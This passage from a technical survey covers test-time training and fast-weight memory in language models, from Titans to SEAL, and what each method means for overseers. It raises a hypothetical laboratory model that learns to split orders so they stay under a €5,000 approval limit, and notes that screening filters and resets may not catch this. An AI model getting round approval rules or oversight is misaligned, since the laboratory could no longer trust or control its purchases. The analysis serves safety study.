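This is softmax attention, so a transformer with frozen weights and a model with fast weights solve the same small learning problem as they read. The transformer does it by keeping the examples, while the model with fast weights fits a function to them.

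### The Titans update

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, build a neural memory module on this loss and add two terms. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) summarises the change as test-time training with momentum and weight decay. With M for the module's fast weights, and letters slightly different from the original, the update at token t is

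Sₜ = μₜ Sₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

The model computes μₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from each token, so it learns in training when to write strongly and when to forget. It reads from the module by running the query through M without changing M's weights.

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient ∇ℓ the "surprise". For a matrix memory it is 2(Mk − v)kᵀ. The 2 appears because their loss has no factor of one half, so a step of 0.5 here has the same effect as a step of 1 in the worked example. The gradient is large when the memory's answer is far from the true value. An unfamiliar chemical formula can cause as large an update as an unfamiliar approval limit, so an overseer who watched only the size of the updates would learn little about what they contain.

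The momentum term μₜSₜ₋₁ carries part of the last update into the next one. Without it, the memory would fail to store important text that follows a surprising passage, because the gradient may become very small after that passage. In the worked example, suppose S was zero before the third write and (−1.32, −1.76) after it. With μ = 0.5 and no forgetting, the memory moves by another (−0.66, −0.88) at the next token even if that token's own gradient is zero. The model can set μ near zero when the subject changes. Momentum also makes an item harder to remove, because its effect is spread over several updates and undoing the first removes only part of it.

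Forgetting works by multiplying the whole memory by 1 − αₜ at each token. With α = 0.01 at every token, about 37 per cent of an item is left after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. Because the factor shrinks everything in the memory equally, it cannot target a particular subject. The model sets αₜ according to what helped prediction in training, so a fact that stays useful for the work may well outlast one that an overseer would prefer to keep.

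Titans uses small networks of one or more layers for the memory M, because a matrix can represent only linear relations between keys and values. Titans reports that models with this memory can handle inputs of more than two million tokens.

### Nested Learning

Some of the same researchers later extended the idea from memory modules to whole models and the way developers train them. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, start from the ordinary training update for a layer with weights W and input x:

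W_new = W − η δ xᵀ,

where δ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output. This too is an outer product, with the input as the key and the error as the value. On this view a network's training is itself a series of writes to an associative memory, and pretraining is a form of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training corpus.

The parts of a model then differ in how often they change. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, stay fixed after release. Behrouz and colleagues compare a simplified feed-forward layer with a linear attention layer whose starting matrix comes from training. Both layers multiply their input by a matrix, and they differ only in that the linear attention layer's matrix keeps changing as the model reads.

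The two kinds of learning share a formula but are not equally powerful. In pretraining, the next-token prediction error passes back through every layer, so the layers adjust to one another over a vast number of examples. A key-value layer learns from its own local loss on a single document.

The paper also proposes a memory made of blocks that change at different speeds, instead of one fast block and one slow one. It claims this lets the model partly recover knowledge that a block has forgotten. As in Google's wake-and-sleep method, clearing the fastest block would therefore not be enough to remove that knowledge.

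### Whether these layers memorise at all

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute the assumption behind all of this, that the inner loop stores keys and values for later use. They studied two published designs: LaCT, on language and on generating new views of a scene, and ViTTT, on image classification.

In one test, they retrained the models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every update made the match between keys and values worse. Both models improved slightly: the language model's perplexity fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and the image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34 to 79.61 per cent. In another test, they used the key in place of the query when reading from the memory, which should ruin any lookup, but perplexity was still 16.18. Taking extra inner steps at test time fitted the values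 better but made the models' predictions worse.

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. If the last layer of the inner network is linear and has no constant term, the output can be rewritten as

o = (W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(q),

where φ is the rest of the inner network and gᵢ comes from the gradient at token i. This has the form of linear attention. Reversing the gradient changes the sign of every gᵢ, and the slow weights can learn to compensate. The extra machinery also turned out to matter little. Stripping LaCT down to plain linear attention raised the language model's perplexity only from 16.43 to 16.80.

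The theorem gives good reason to doubt that the inner network works like a dictionary, or that a lower inner loss means better recall. An overseer could not use the inner loss to gauge how much a layer has retained. But the sum in the theorem has a term for every earlier token, so the fast weights still depend on what the model has read. Irie and Gershman describe linear attention itself as an associative memory.

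The experimental results may also not extend to Titans. Liu and colleagues expect that they will, but did not test it. LaCT and ViTTT both use the loss −vᵀg(k), for which ascent writes −v instead of v. Titans uses squared error, for which a reversed step increases the error and so makes the next reversed step larger. In the worked example, where the right value for the third answer is 0, one reversed step would take it from 2.2 to 4.4, and a second would double the error again. Forgetting or small steps might limit this growth, but a change of sign in the slow weights would not cancel it.

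Average prediction loss is also an insensitive measure of whether a layer stores particular facts. Tandon and colleagues tested a similar simplification, reading with the key instead of the query and skipping the latest update, on a model that could attend directly to the last 8,000 tokens. The loss rose from 2.818 to 2.819, which they regard as no real difference. But the same kind of model without any test-time layer scored 2.827. Because removing the whole layer raises the loss by only 0.009, damage to its lookup could hardly show up in the average. Testing recall of one specific fact from far back in the text would be more informative.

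### What is left of the line between context and weights

A developer's promise never to update a model's weights during use would have no clear meaning for linear attention. Linear attention updates stored numbers at every token, which breaks the promise if those numbers count as weights but not if they count as a frozen model's record of its context. A useful rule has to refer to what happens to the stored numbers, whatever the developer calls them.

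The most important question about changes to the weights W is how long they last. The update equations apply whether or not W is reset after each document. An operator can make a temporary memory last just by saving the final W and using it as the starting W next time.

The number of values a system can change as it reads limits how much it can learn before new items damage old ones. The delta-rule model that read Wikipedia had about 130,000 such values compared with 89.9 million trained weights, or roughly 0.14 per cent as many. Tandon and colleagues' method has far more room to learn because it updates full-sized feed-forward layers in a quarter of the network. Limiting the number of changeable values, like limiting context length, protects mainly against broad learning.

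All users share the slow weights and the starting value of W. Changes to W normally stay within one session, unless the operator saves one customer's final W and uses it as the starting W for everyone.

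## Experiments with weight changes that last for one document or task

If the operator discards the updated weights after each document or task, the system starts the next one with the weights its developer released. Whether a domain restriction holds then depends on how much the system can learn before the reset and whether any of its output is kept afterward. Researchers have tested temporary updates on long texts, puzzles, and open problems in mathematics and engineering, but none of them used a domain-restricted model. The language models they used were trained on broad collections of text, so the results apply most directly to systems that already have the background to understand what they read.

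### Training on the text being read

Tandon and colleagues call their method TTT-E2E, for end-to-end test-time training. The fast weights no longer learn to match keys with values. They learn from the ordinary next-token loss, the same measure that researchers use to judge the model. With a long document, the model repeats three steps:

1. It reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from the tokens before it.
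2. It averages the gradient of the loss over these predictions and takes one gradient step.
3. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the updated weights.

For batch i, with b = 1,000 tokens, the update is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η (1/b) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁).

A document of 128,000 tokens therefore produces 128 updates.

The weights stay the same within a batch, so the model needs another way to retain what it has just read. TTT-E2E uses sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. At the end of the document, the window covers the last 8 batches, and the model has to rely mainly on its updated weights for the first 120.

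The updates change only the feed-forward (MLP) layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks, where a block is one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. Tandon and colleagues froze the attention layers because updating them made training unstable. They chose a quarter after tests on a model with 760 million weights and 24 blocks. When they updated only 1 or 3 blocks, the model did worse than full attention on long texts. Updating 6 avoided this, and updating 12 was hardly better. Those 6 blocks hold about 88 million weights that the updates can change. Each of the 6 blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

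As with the key-value layers, the developer uses an outer loop before release to train starting weights that suit these updates. In a small experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed all the attention layers from a transformer, so that it had access to only the current token. Test-time updates improved this model only slightly when it began with ordinary weights, but when it began with weights trained for such updates, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention. The ability to learn from a document therefore comes largely from the developer's training before release.

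For the main test, Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens and measured their loss on books. TTT-E2E's loss stayed below that of full attention by the same small margin up to 128,000 tokens, while two other designs with smaller fixed-size memories fell behind as the texts grew longer. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because the computation it needs per token does not grow with the length of the text. Its main practical weakness is training, which took 3.4 times as long as for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens. Developers usually spend most of their training compute on such short texts.

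Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of each text, and it is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so the lead alone doesn't show that the model learned much from the books. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because a frozen model's weights have to suit everything that might come later, whereas TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the next batch. The updates do matter further on, since a model with the same 8,000-token window but no updates had the highest loss of all the designs at 128,000 tokens.

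TTT-E2E also trains on the model's own output once there is enough of it to fill a batch. An agent that drafted a long plan would therefore update its weights on that plan. Tandon and colleagues did only limited tests of this. Their models continued passages from books for 8,000 tokens, and a second language model assigned higher probability to these continuations than to those from a model with full attention. The researchers also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable.

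### Good prediction without exact recall

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide a short string in a long, unrelated text, then ask the model for the string. Tandon and colleagues used three versions, with a pass key, a number and a long random identifier as the needle. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E scored 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03, against 0.99, 0.86 and 0.64 for full attention.

The pass-key scores at shorter lengths suggest where the few successes came from:

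| Length of text | Share inside the window | TTT-E2E | Same window, no updates | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 32,000 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a model that finds every needle inside its attention window and none outside it would score about the figure in the second column. TTT-E2E scores no higher than that, and no higher than the model without updates. The test gives no evidence that the 120 updates preserved any information about needles that had left the window.

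A model can predict well on average and still fail a needle-in-a-haystack test, because the needle has almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose the needle is a seven-digit number and the model guesses each digit with probability 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, per digit and 16.1 for the whole number. Averaged over 128,000 tokens, this adds about 0.00013, and Tandon and colleagues regard even a difference of 0.001 as too small to be statistically significant. Gradient steps on next-token loss also favour information that helps predict other text, such as a book's subject and vocabulary, and a random number that occurs once does not help.

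In the materials laboratory, a €5,000 approval limit mentioned once in an email is much like the needle in a needle-in-a-haystack test. A model of this kind would probably lose the figure soon after the email left its window. But if the limit affects forty documents, retaining it helps the model predict the later ones, so the updates should tend to preserve it. Tandon and colleagues did not test facts that recur like this.

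The experiment is even less informative about skills. The models had no instruction training, and no test required them to apply a method learned from a text. Lower loss on a book could come from learning the characters' names or the author's habits.

Resetting the weights is also a design choice, and it can reduce performance. Tandon and colleagues mention earlier work on a robot controller that learned from its video stream, in which test-time training helped much more without resets. If the same holds for language models, operators will have a reason to keep temporary updates.

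### Adding updates to an existing model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, start from a finished model instead of training a new one. A feed-forward layer first expands each token's representation into a long list of activations z, then multiplies this list by a final matrix W. In their method, only W changes during use. After each chunk of text, the model applies

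W_new = W + η Σₜ vₜ zₜᵀ.

This is the additive rule of linear attention, with the activations as keys. The values vₜ come from the tokens that follow, because the aim is to predict them. If "Tuesday" comes after "Harrow" in one chunk, the update makes "Tuesday" more likely when "Harrow" appears again. Feng and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which different tokens have nearly perpendicular representations. At the end of each document, W returns to its pretrained value.

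The model still needs further training before it can use these updates well. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 35 billion more tokens, and gave a comparison model the same training without updates. They tested both on RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-context tasks, including needle tests. Updates raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000. They also raised the scores of two larger models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, by 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens.

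All three models keep full attention, so the updates may only help them use text that is still in context. A better test of storage is a 4-billion-parameter model that Feng and colleagues trained from scratch with sliding-window attention. The updates raised its RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9 to 26.8 per cent, so the weights probably carried some information from text that had left the window, unlike in TTT-E2E. The comparison with TTT-E2E is loose, because RULER averages over several kinds of task and the two methods train their fast weights on different losses.

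The gains nearly vanished on more realistic questions in *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 tokens each. Updates raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent, or one more correct answer, and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent, or nine fewer.

Wu and colleagues suspected that irrelevant chat was swamping the useful passages, since every chunk changes the weights with equal strength. They tested this on the Llama model, using the benchmark's record of where each answer was. Strengthening the updates on chunks with the answer raised accuracy from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent, while strengthening them on the other chunks lowered it to 29.6 per cent.

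Their remedy, Select-TTT, estimates how relevant each chunk is to the user's question. For chunk i, it measures a loss sᵢ on the words of the question, using the positions in the chunk that predict those words best. It then multiplies the chunk's update by

λᵢ = T exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/τ),

where T is the number of chunks and τ is 0.1 by default, with a cap to stop any one chunk from dominating. Four chunks with losses of 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.2 get multipliers of 2.14, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.29. The average stays at one, so a relevant chunk gains strength at the expense of the rest. Accuracy rose to 37.4 per cent for Llama and 28.8 for Qwen. These are gains of 19 and 17 answers over equal-strength updates, large enough to take seriously but still from a single benchmark of 500 questions. On a second benchmark of chat histories, the gains were only 1.5 points and 0.7 points.

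Select-TTT works only if the model has the question before it reads the documents, and what the weights store depends on both. If someone asks the materials model how to get a chemical sooner, the passages on purchasing will affect the weights more than they would if the question were about conductivity. An overseer would therefore need the questions as well as the documents to estimate what the model had retained.

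Most of the improvement still came from ordinary training. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on questions about long documents, accuracy rose from 27.2 to 35.0 per cent without test-time updates. Training with equal-strength test-time updates raised it to 35.6 per cent, and training with selective updates raised it to 37.4 per cent.

Weight changes can also help a model search a text that stays in its context. Bansal et al. (2026), in *Let's (not) Just Put Things in Context*, briefly train a model on one long text, changing only the weights that form its queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-context benchmarks. Because the facts remain in the context, where a supervisor can read them, this design fits best, of those tested on long texts, with a restriction that relies on runtime knowledge being visible. However,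 it would also help a model find the one email that mentions the approval limit.

### Titans and an attempt to reproduce it

The Titans results are the best evidence in this section that temporary weights can hold exact facts. Behrouz and colleagues ran three needle-in-a-haystack tests on their neural memory module without attention, so any recall had to come through the memory. At 16,000 tokens it scored 96.2, 80.2 and 80.6 per cent. DeltaNet, whose memory is a single matrix with no forgetting, scored 71.4, 5.4 and 0 per cent. The best combination of memory and attention scored above 95 per cent on all three tests.

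These tests stop at 16,000 tokens, well below the two million in the paper's headline claim. For very long texts, Behrouz and colleagues use BABILong, a benchmark that requires a model to combine facts scattered through a long document. After fine-tuning on the task, a small Titans model outperformed GPT-4 and a Llama model about 70 times its size that could retrieve passages from the text. The comparison favours Titans because neither larger model had the same fine-tuning. The language models in the paper have at most 760 million parameters.

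Tandon and colleagues got less encouraging results from a 3-billion-parameter model with a different key-value memory, which they say is built similarly to Titans. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04 on their three needle tests, about the same as TTT-E2E. The low scores could be due to the longer texts or to the lack of features such as Titans' forgetting term, so they do not refute the Titans results at 16,000 tokens.

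In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version of the model from the description by Behrouz and colleagues, who had not released their code. They had to guess several details, such as the number of attention layers. The memory helped when they trained it together with the rest of the network. In a test of predicting the next film a person would watch, adding the memory raised a ranking measure from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established method without it still did slightly better.

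To test learning after training, Di Nepi and colleagues then trained the system on 30 per cent of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory continue to learn from new text. After 50 passes, accuracy at filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly got worse. They conclude that updating the memory alone is not enough when the rest of the network is frozen. One explanation they offer is that the frozen layers keep producing the same kinds of keys and values while the memory moves away from what those layers can use.

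This was a small test. The system read at most 512 tokens at a time and at best filled in only about 5 per cent of the missing words correctly. The test also measured general improvement over a large collection rather than recall of one document, so both sets of results could be right. It weakly suggests that a memory added to a restricted model after release would learn little. A developer who wanted a useful memory would have to train it together with the model, and could choose the training text to suit the restriction.

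### Training on a single puzzle

Test-time training can also prepare a model for a single task. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained adapters for these puzzles. As Tandon and colleagues describe the approach, the system makes altered copies of the puzzle's own examples, such as rotated grids, and trains on them before it answers. Akyürek and colleagues scored 53.0 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 61.9 per cent when they combined the model with a method that searches for short programs.

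Those scores are now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first edition of the puzzles. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions on the third edition, which is much harder. Claude Opus 5's score comes from a different set of puzzles than Akyürek and colleagues used, but the gap is so large that training on each puzzle is clearly no longer the only way to do well.

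The result still matters here because the model gained ability without receiving new facts. All its training examples came from the puzzle it had to solve. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a similar method for proofs. According to Tandon and colleagues, it generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning. In either case, a log of documents would contain only the original problem and none of the many others the system had practised on.

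It is less clear how much of this ability was new. HunterJay's doubt about fine-tuning on small amounts of data also applies here, because the training may mostly have brought out rules the model already partly knew, such as reflection and counting.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually do this before release, on many problems. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) do it after release on a single problem, hoping to find a better solution than any known, and call the method TTT-Discover.

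The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a LoRA adapter. At each of 50 steps it makes 512 attempts, usually by writing a program, in 8 groups of 64. Each group starts from one earlier solution, chosen partly for its score and partly because the search has not explored it much. A checking program scores the attempts, and the system takes one gradient step on the whole batch. A full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

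The training rule favours exceptional attempts over average ones. Suppose three attempts earn rewards R of 1, 2 and 3. A standard method might subtract the average reward, so that the attempts count −1, 0 and +1 in the update. TTT-Discover instead divides each attempt's exp(βR) by the average of exp(βR) over all the attempts, then subtracts one. With β = 2, the attempts count −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the update discourages the middle attempt and reinforces the best one more strongly. The method adjusts β during training and penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

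In mathematics, Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. They also improved the bound for one of two related inequalities, but did not beat the best result on the other, and they only tied the best result on a circle-packing problem. In a competition to speed up a calculation on graphics chips, their best program took 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On another chip-programming task, the method was not clearly faster than the best human.

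With frozen weights and 25,600 independent attempts, the same model produced a program that took 9,220 microseconds on the first chip task. That is more than four times as long as after training, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight updates, because the frozen model also could not build on its earlier solutions. The system mainly gained skill at one problem. For example, the successful chip programs merged several small operations to reduce memory traffic, a known technique that the model learned to apply better.

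This design matters for a knowledge restriction because resetting the weights does not remove what the model produced. An operator can delete the adapter after the run, but the program that the model wrote remains and works just as well. If the materials model temporarily learned how to get around the laboratory's rules and wrote a purchasing plan, the plan would still exist after the weights returned to their released values.

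The other is that the model learns from scores as well as from text. Suppose the laboratory rewarded the materials model according to how soon its orders arrived. Splitting large orders would earn high rewards, and the model could learn to do it without reading anything about approval limits, so a filter that screens documents would not prevent it. For now, training this way on real purchases is far from practical, since no laboratory can place 25,600 trial orders. It would require a simulator of the laboratory's purchasing process or a method that needs far fewer attempts.

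*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of programming tasks in which most attempts earn an informative score, used fewer attempts, 320 in total. It found that one or two training steps worked best and that more made the model worse. At one learning rate, success peaked at 55.0 per cent after the first step and then fell. The paper's explanation is that the best length of training depends on how much information the rewards contain. TTT-Discover also has a different goal: it needs only one excellent solution, so it can tolerate a model that has become worse on average.

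These methods depend on a program that can check the attempts. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) instead trains a model towards answers that a population of its variants agrees on. On single tasks, average accuracy rose by up to 31.7 per cent relative to the original model. Agreement is less reliable than a checker because the variants can share a mistake, but it would allow this kind of training on office work that no program can score.

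### Weight updates compared with written notes

Reinforcement learning at test time may not need weight changes. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the TTT-Discover search procedure but froze the model's weights and gave it two sets of notes. One set contains practical lessons, such as why programs failed, and the other contains ideas that raised the score and when each applies. The model writes and revises both sets and consults them before new attempts.

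The table compares the best results with gpt-oss-120b from the two papers.

| Method | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.5100 | 0.9344 |
| Frozen weights, building on earlier solutions | 0.380945 | 1.5060 | 0.9537 |
| Weight updates | 0.380876 | 1.5029 | 0.9591 |
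| Frozen weights with notes | 0.380862 | 1.5027 | 0.9608 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the best estimate of what the weight updates add, because both use the same search procedure. The updates help on all three problems, but the notes help slightly more. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested a second search procedure, and found that notes beat weight updates on all five problems they tried across the two procedures. They estimate that notes need 83 to 85 per cent less computation than weight updates.

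The lead over weight updates is less certain than the cost saving. Liu, Chen and colleagues took the reinforcement-learning scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the experiments. Each figure is also the best result of a search that involves chance. Chance seems able to matter a lot, since in the first column independent attempts did better than attempts that built on earlier solutions.

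*HarnessTTT* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its experiment, one model writes the program, or harness, around a second model, which stays frozen and does the task. With the same number of attempts, updating the weights of the harness-writing model gave better results sooner than updating the context. The two studies differ in what the model has to learn and in the quality of the notes, so neither shows which method is better in general.

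If notes are usually good enough, operators of ordinary systems can get most of the benefit of task-specific learning from text that people can read and delete, which would support HunterJay's case for text memory. But Liu, Chen and colleagues chose notes because they expected current models to know enough to use them. Their models knew a lot of mathematics and programming before the search began, and a restricted model would lack the equivalent background in its missing subjects.

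## Experiments with weight changes that are kept

If an operator keeps the updated weights, each new update modifies a model that earlier updates have already changed. The model can build on what it learned earlier, but a new update can also damage that learning and the abilities the model had at release. Researchers have tried several ways to make lasting updates, which differ in how much the model loses, how many updates in a row it can take, and whether anyone could later remove an update. None of the models in these experiments was domain-restricted.

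### Self-edits

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own fine-tuning data. They call the method SEAL and the text the model writes a self-edit. In their main experiment, a self-edit is a list of implications of a passage. For Harrow's terms, it might include "An order ready on Wednesday will wait until the following Tuesday", which the terms do not state directly.

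One round of training has five steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, the system fine-tunes a copy of the model on it, using a LoRA adapter.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system keeps the self-edit whose copy answered best, and discards the copies.
5. After doing this for 50 passages, the system fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning self-edits, so that it writes more like them.

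Fine-tuning on a self-edit E changes the model's weights from θ to θ′ = FT(θ, E), and the reward is the updated model's accuracy on the questions. The same self-edit can receive a different reward once θ has changed, so the system collects new self-edits in every round.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They then tested it on 974 questions about 200 other passages from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from the passage. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

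| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage alone, but much more when the training data also restated the content. This partly addresses HunterJay's doubt that a month of work records is enough data for fine-tuning, because a model can turn a few records into many by rewriting them.

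SEAL's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4.1's data comes to about seven questions, too few to mean much. Its lead of 4.4 points on the 200 passages together is more convincing. Even with the best result, 47.0 per cent, the net gain equals only about a fifth of the questions the model had previously got wrong.

The right-hand column describes one training run on all the passages, so it does not test successive updates. To test those, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model eight passages in turn, kept each update, and retested it on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL's reward does not measure retention, and the researchers suggest adding a penalty for forgetting.

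The method takes a lot of compute to train. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round needs 750 tests, three for each of 250 self-edits, and took about six hours on two H100 chips. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which a laboratory's emails don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in context.

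SEAL also works on the ARC puzzles, where the self-edit specifies how to alter the examples and what learning rate to use. After reinforcement learning, self-edits led to a correct answer in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent before. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a small model could solve them with the right training settings.

Self-edits are useful to an overseer because they are text. In the materials laboratory, the order, the email and the permit all look harmless, but a self-edit might contain the line "Three orders of €2,000 need no safety officer", which a filter could catch before the model trains on it. However, the reward depends only on test scores, so nothing keeps the self-edits readable. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 successor, makes their form less predictable by letting the model write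 its own template instead of following a fixed one.

Undoing a self-edit is harder than reading it because, as with nightly fine-tuning, an operator would have to restore an earlier version of the weights and then repeat all the later edits.

### Why new training damages old learning

The decline over eight passages is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting. A gradient step reduces the loss on the new text and takes no account of anything else. To a first approximation, a step of size η changes the loss on older material by

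−η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

If the two gradients are (3, −1) and (−2, 1), their dot product is −7, and a training step on the new material with η = 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.07. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, the step would reduce the old loss too.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes three kinds of remedy for forgetting. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training data, which requires storage and may raise privacy problems. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Architectural methods give each task its own weights, which protects old learning well but makes it harder for one task to benefit from another.

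All three remedies protect earlier learning regardless of subject. One that preserves the materials model's knowledge of chemistry from month to month would also preserve the approval limit it learned in March. Forgetting happens to help somewhat in keeping a model restricted to its domain, and successful continual learning removes that help.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, try to confine each update to weights that little else depends on. They replace one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, which has a million slots, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. The memory layer works much like attention, except that its keys and values are trained weights instead of being computed from the current text. Each token uses only a few of the slots.

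For each batch of new text, the system selects the slots that this text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It borrows the score from document search, where the same formula finds words that are distinctive of a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch uses slot i, B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and b(i) is the number of those background batches that use slot i. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that receives 0.4 per cent of the batch's lookups and appears in 9 background batches scores about 0.018. A slot that receives 1 per cent of the lookups but appears in 900 background batches scores about 0.001. The second slot is probably used for general functions such as grammar, so the system doesn't change it. To learn single facts, the system changes the values of the 500 highest-scoring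 slots, which make up 0.05 per cent of the memory.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with a batch of paraphrases for each. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a collection of general questions that the updates did not cover. Full fine-tuning cut the score by 89 per cent, LoRA by 71 per cent and sparse memory fine-tuning by 11 per cent. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two methods.

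The methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, because Lin and colleagues chose the best one for each. Sparse updates still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimiser. With the simple optimiser that suited the memory layer, full fine-tuning scored at most 0.65 on the new facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score on NaturalQuestions fell to 0.01. Sparse updates scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

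In a second test, the model took one training step on each of 1,824 roughly paragraph-length Wikipedia passages, using machine-written variations of each passage. With sparse updates, the model again did as well on the new material as with the other methods, and it forgot much less. This is by far the longest series of lasting updates among these experiments. But the test questions were direct requests for facts in the training text, so the results show that the model could recall a fact in new wording and give little evidence about whether it could draw conclusions from several facts.

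Each fact is also easier to locate than usual. Lin and colleagues found that the paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically share 100 to 500 slots. In two of their three examples, including one about the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, changing 25 slots was enough for a correct answer. An operator could therefore log the value of every slot before an update and restore the old values later to remove a fact. However, a later fact may have changed some of the same slots, and Lin and colleagues did not test removal. The log might also help with inspection, since an overseer could ask the model about approval limits and check whether it used any recently changed slots.

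Developers may not need to plan for memory layers before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and again finds little forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning learned little and severely reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation uses two versions of the same model. The teacher gets the new material in its context, while the student gets only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Eventually the student answers as if it had the material in its context.

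Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, express the difference between the two as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D = Σ_y p_student(y) log[p_student(y) / p_teacher(y)].

Suppose the student gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.02, the teacher gives it 0.9, and all other answers are grouped as one alternative. The divergence is then about 2.16, and it falls to about 0.01 once the student's probability reaches 0.85. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by swapping the student and teacher in the formula.

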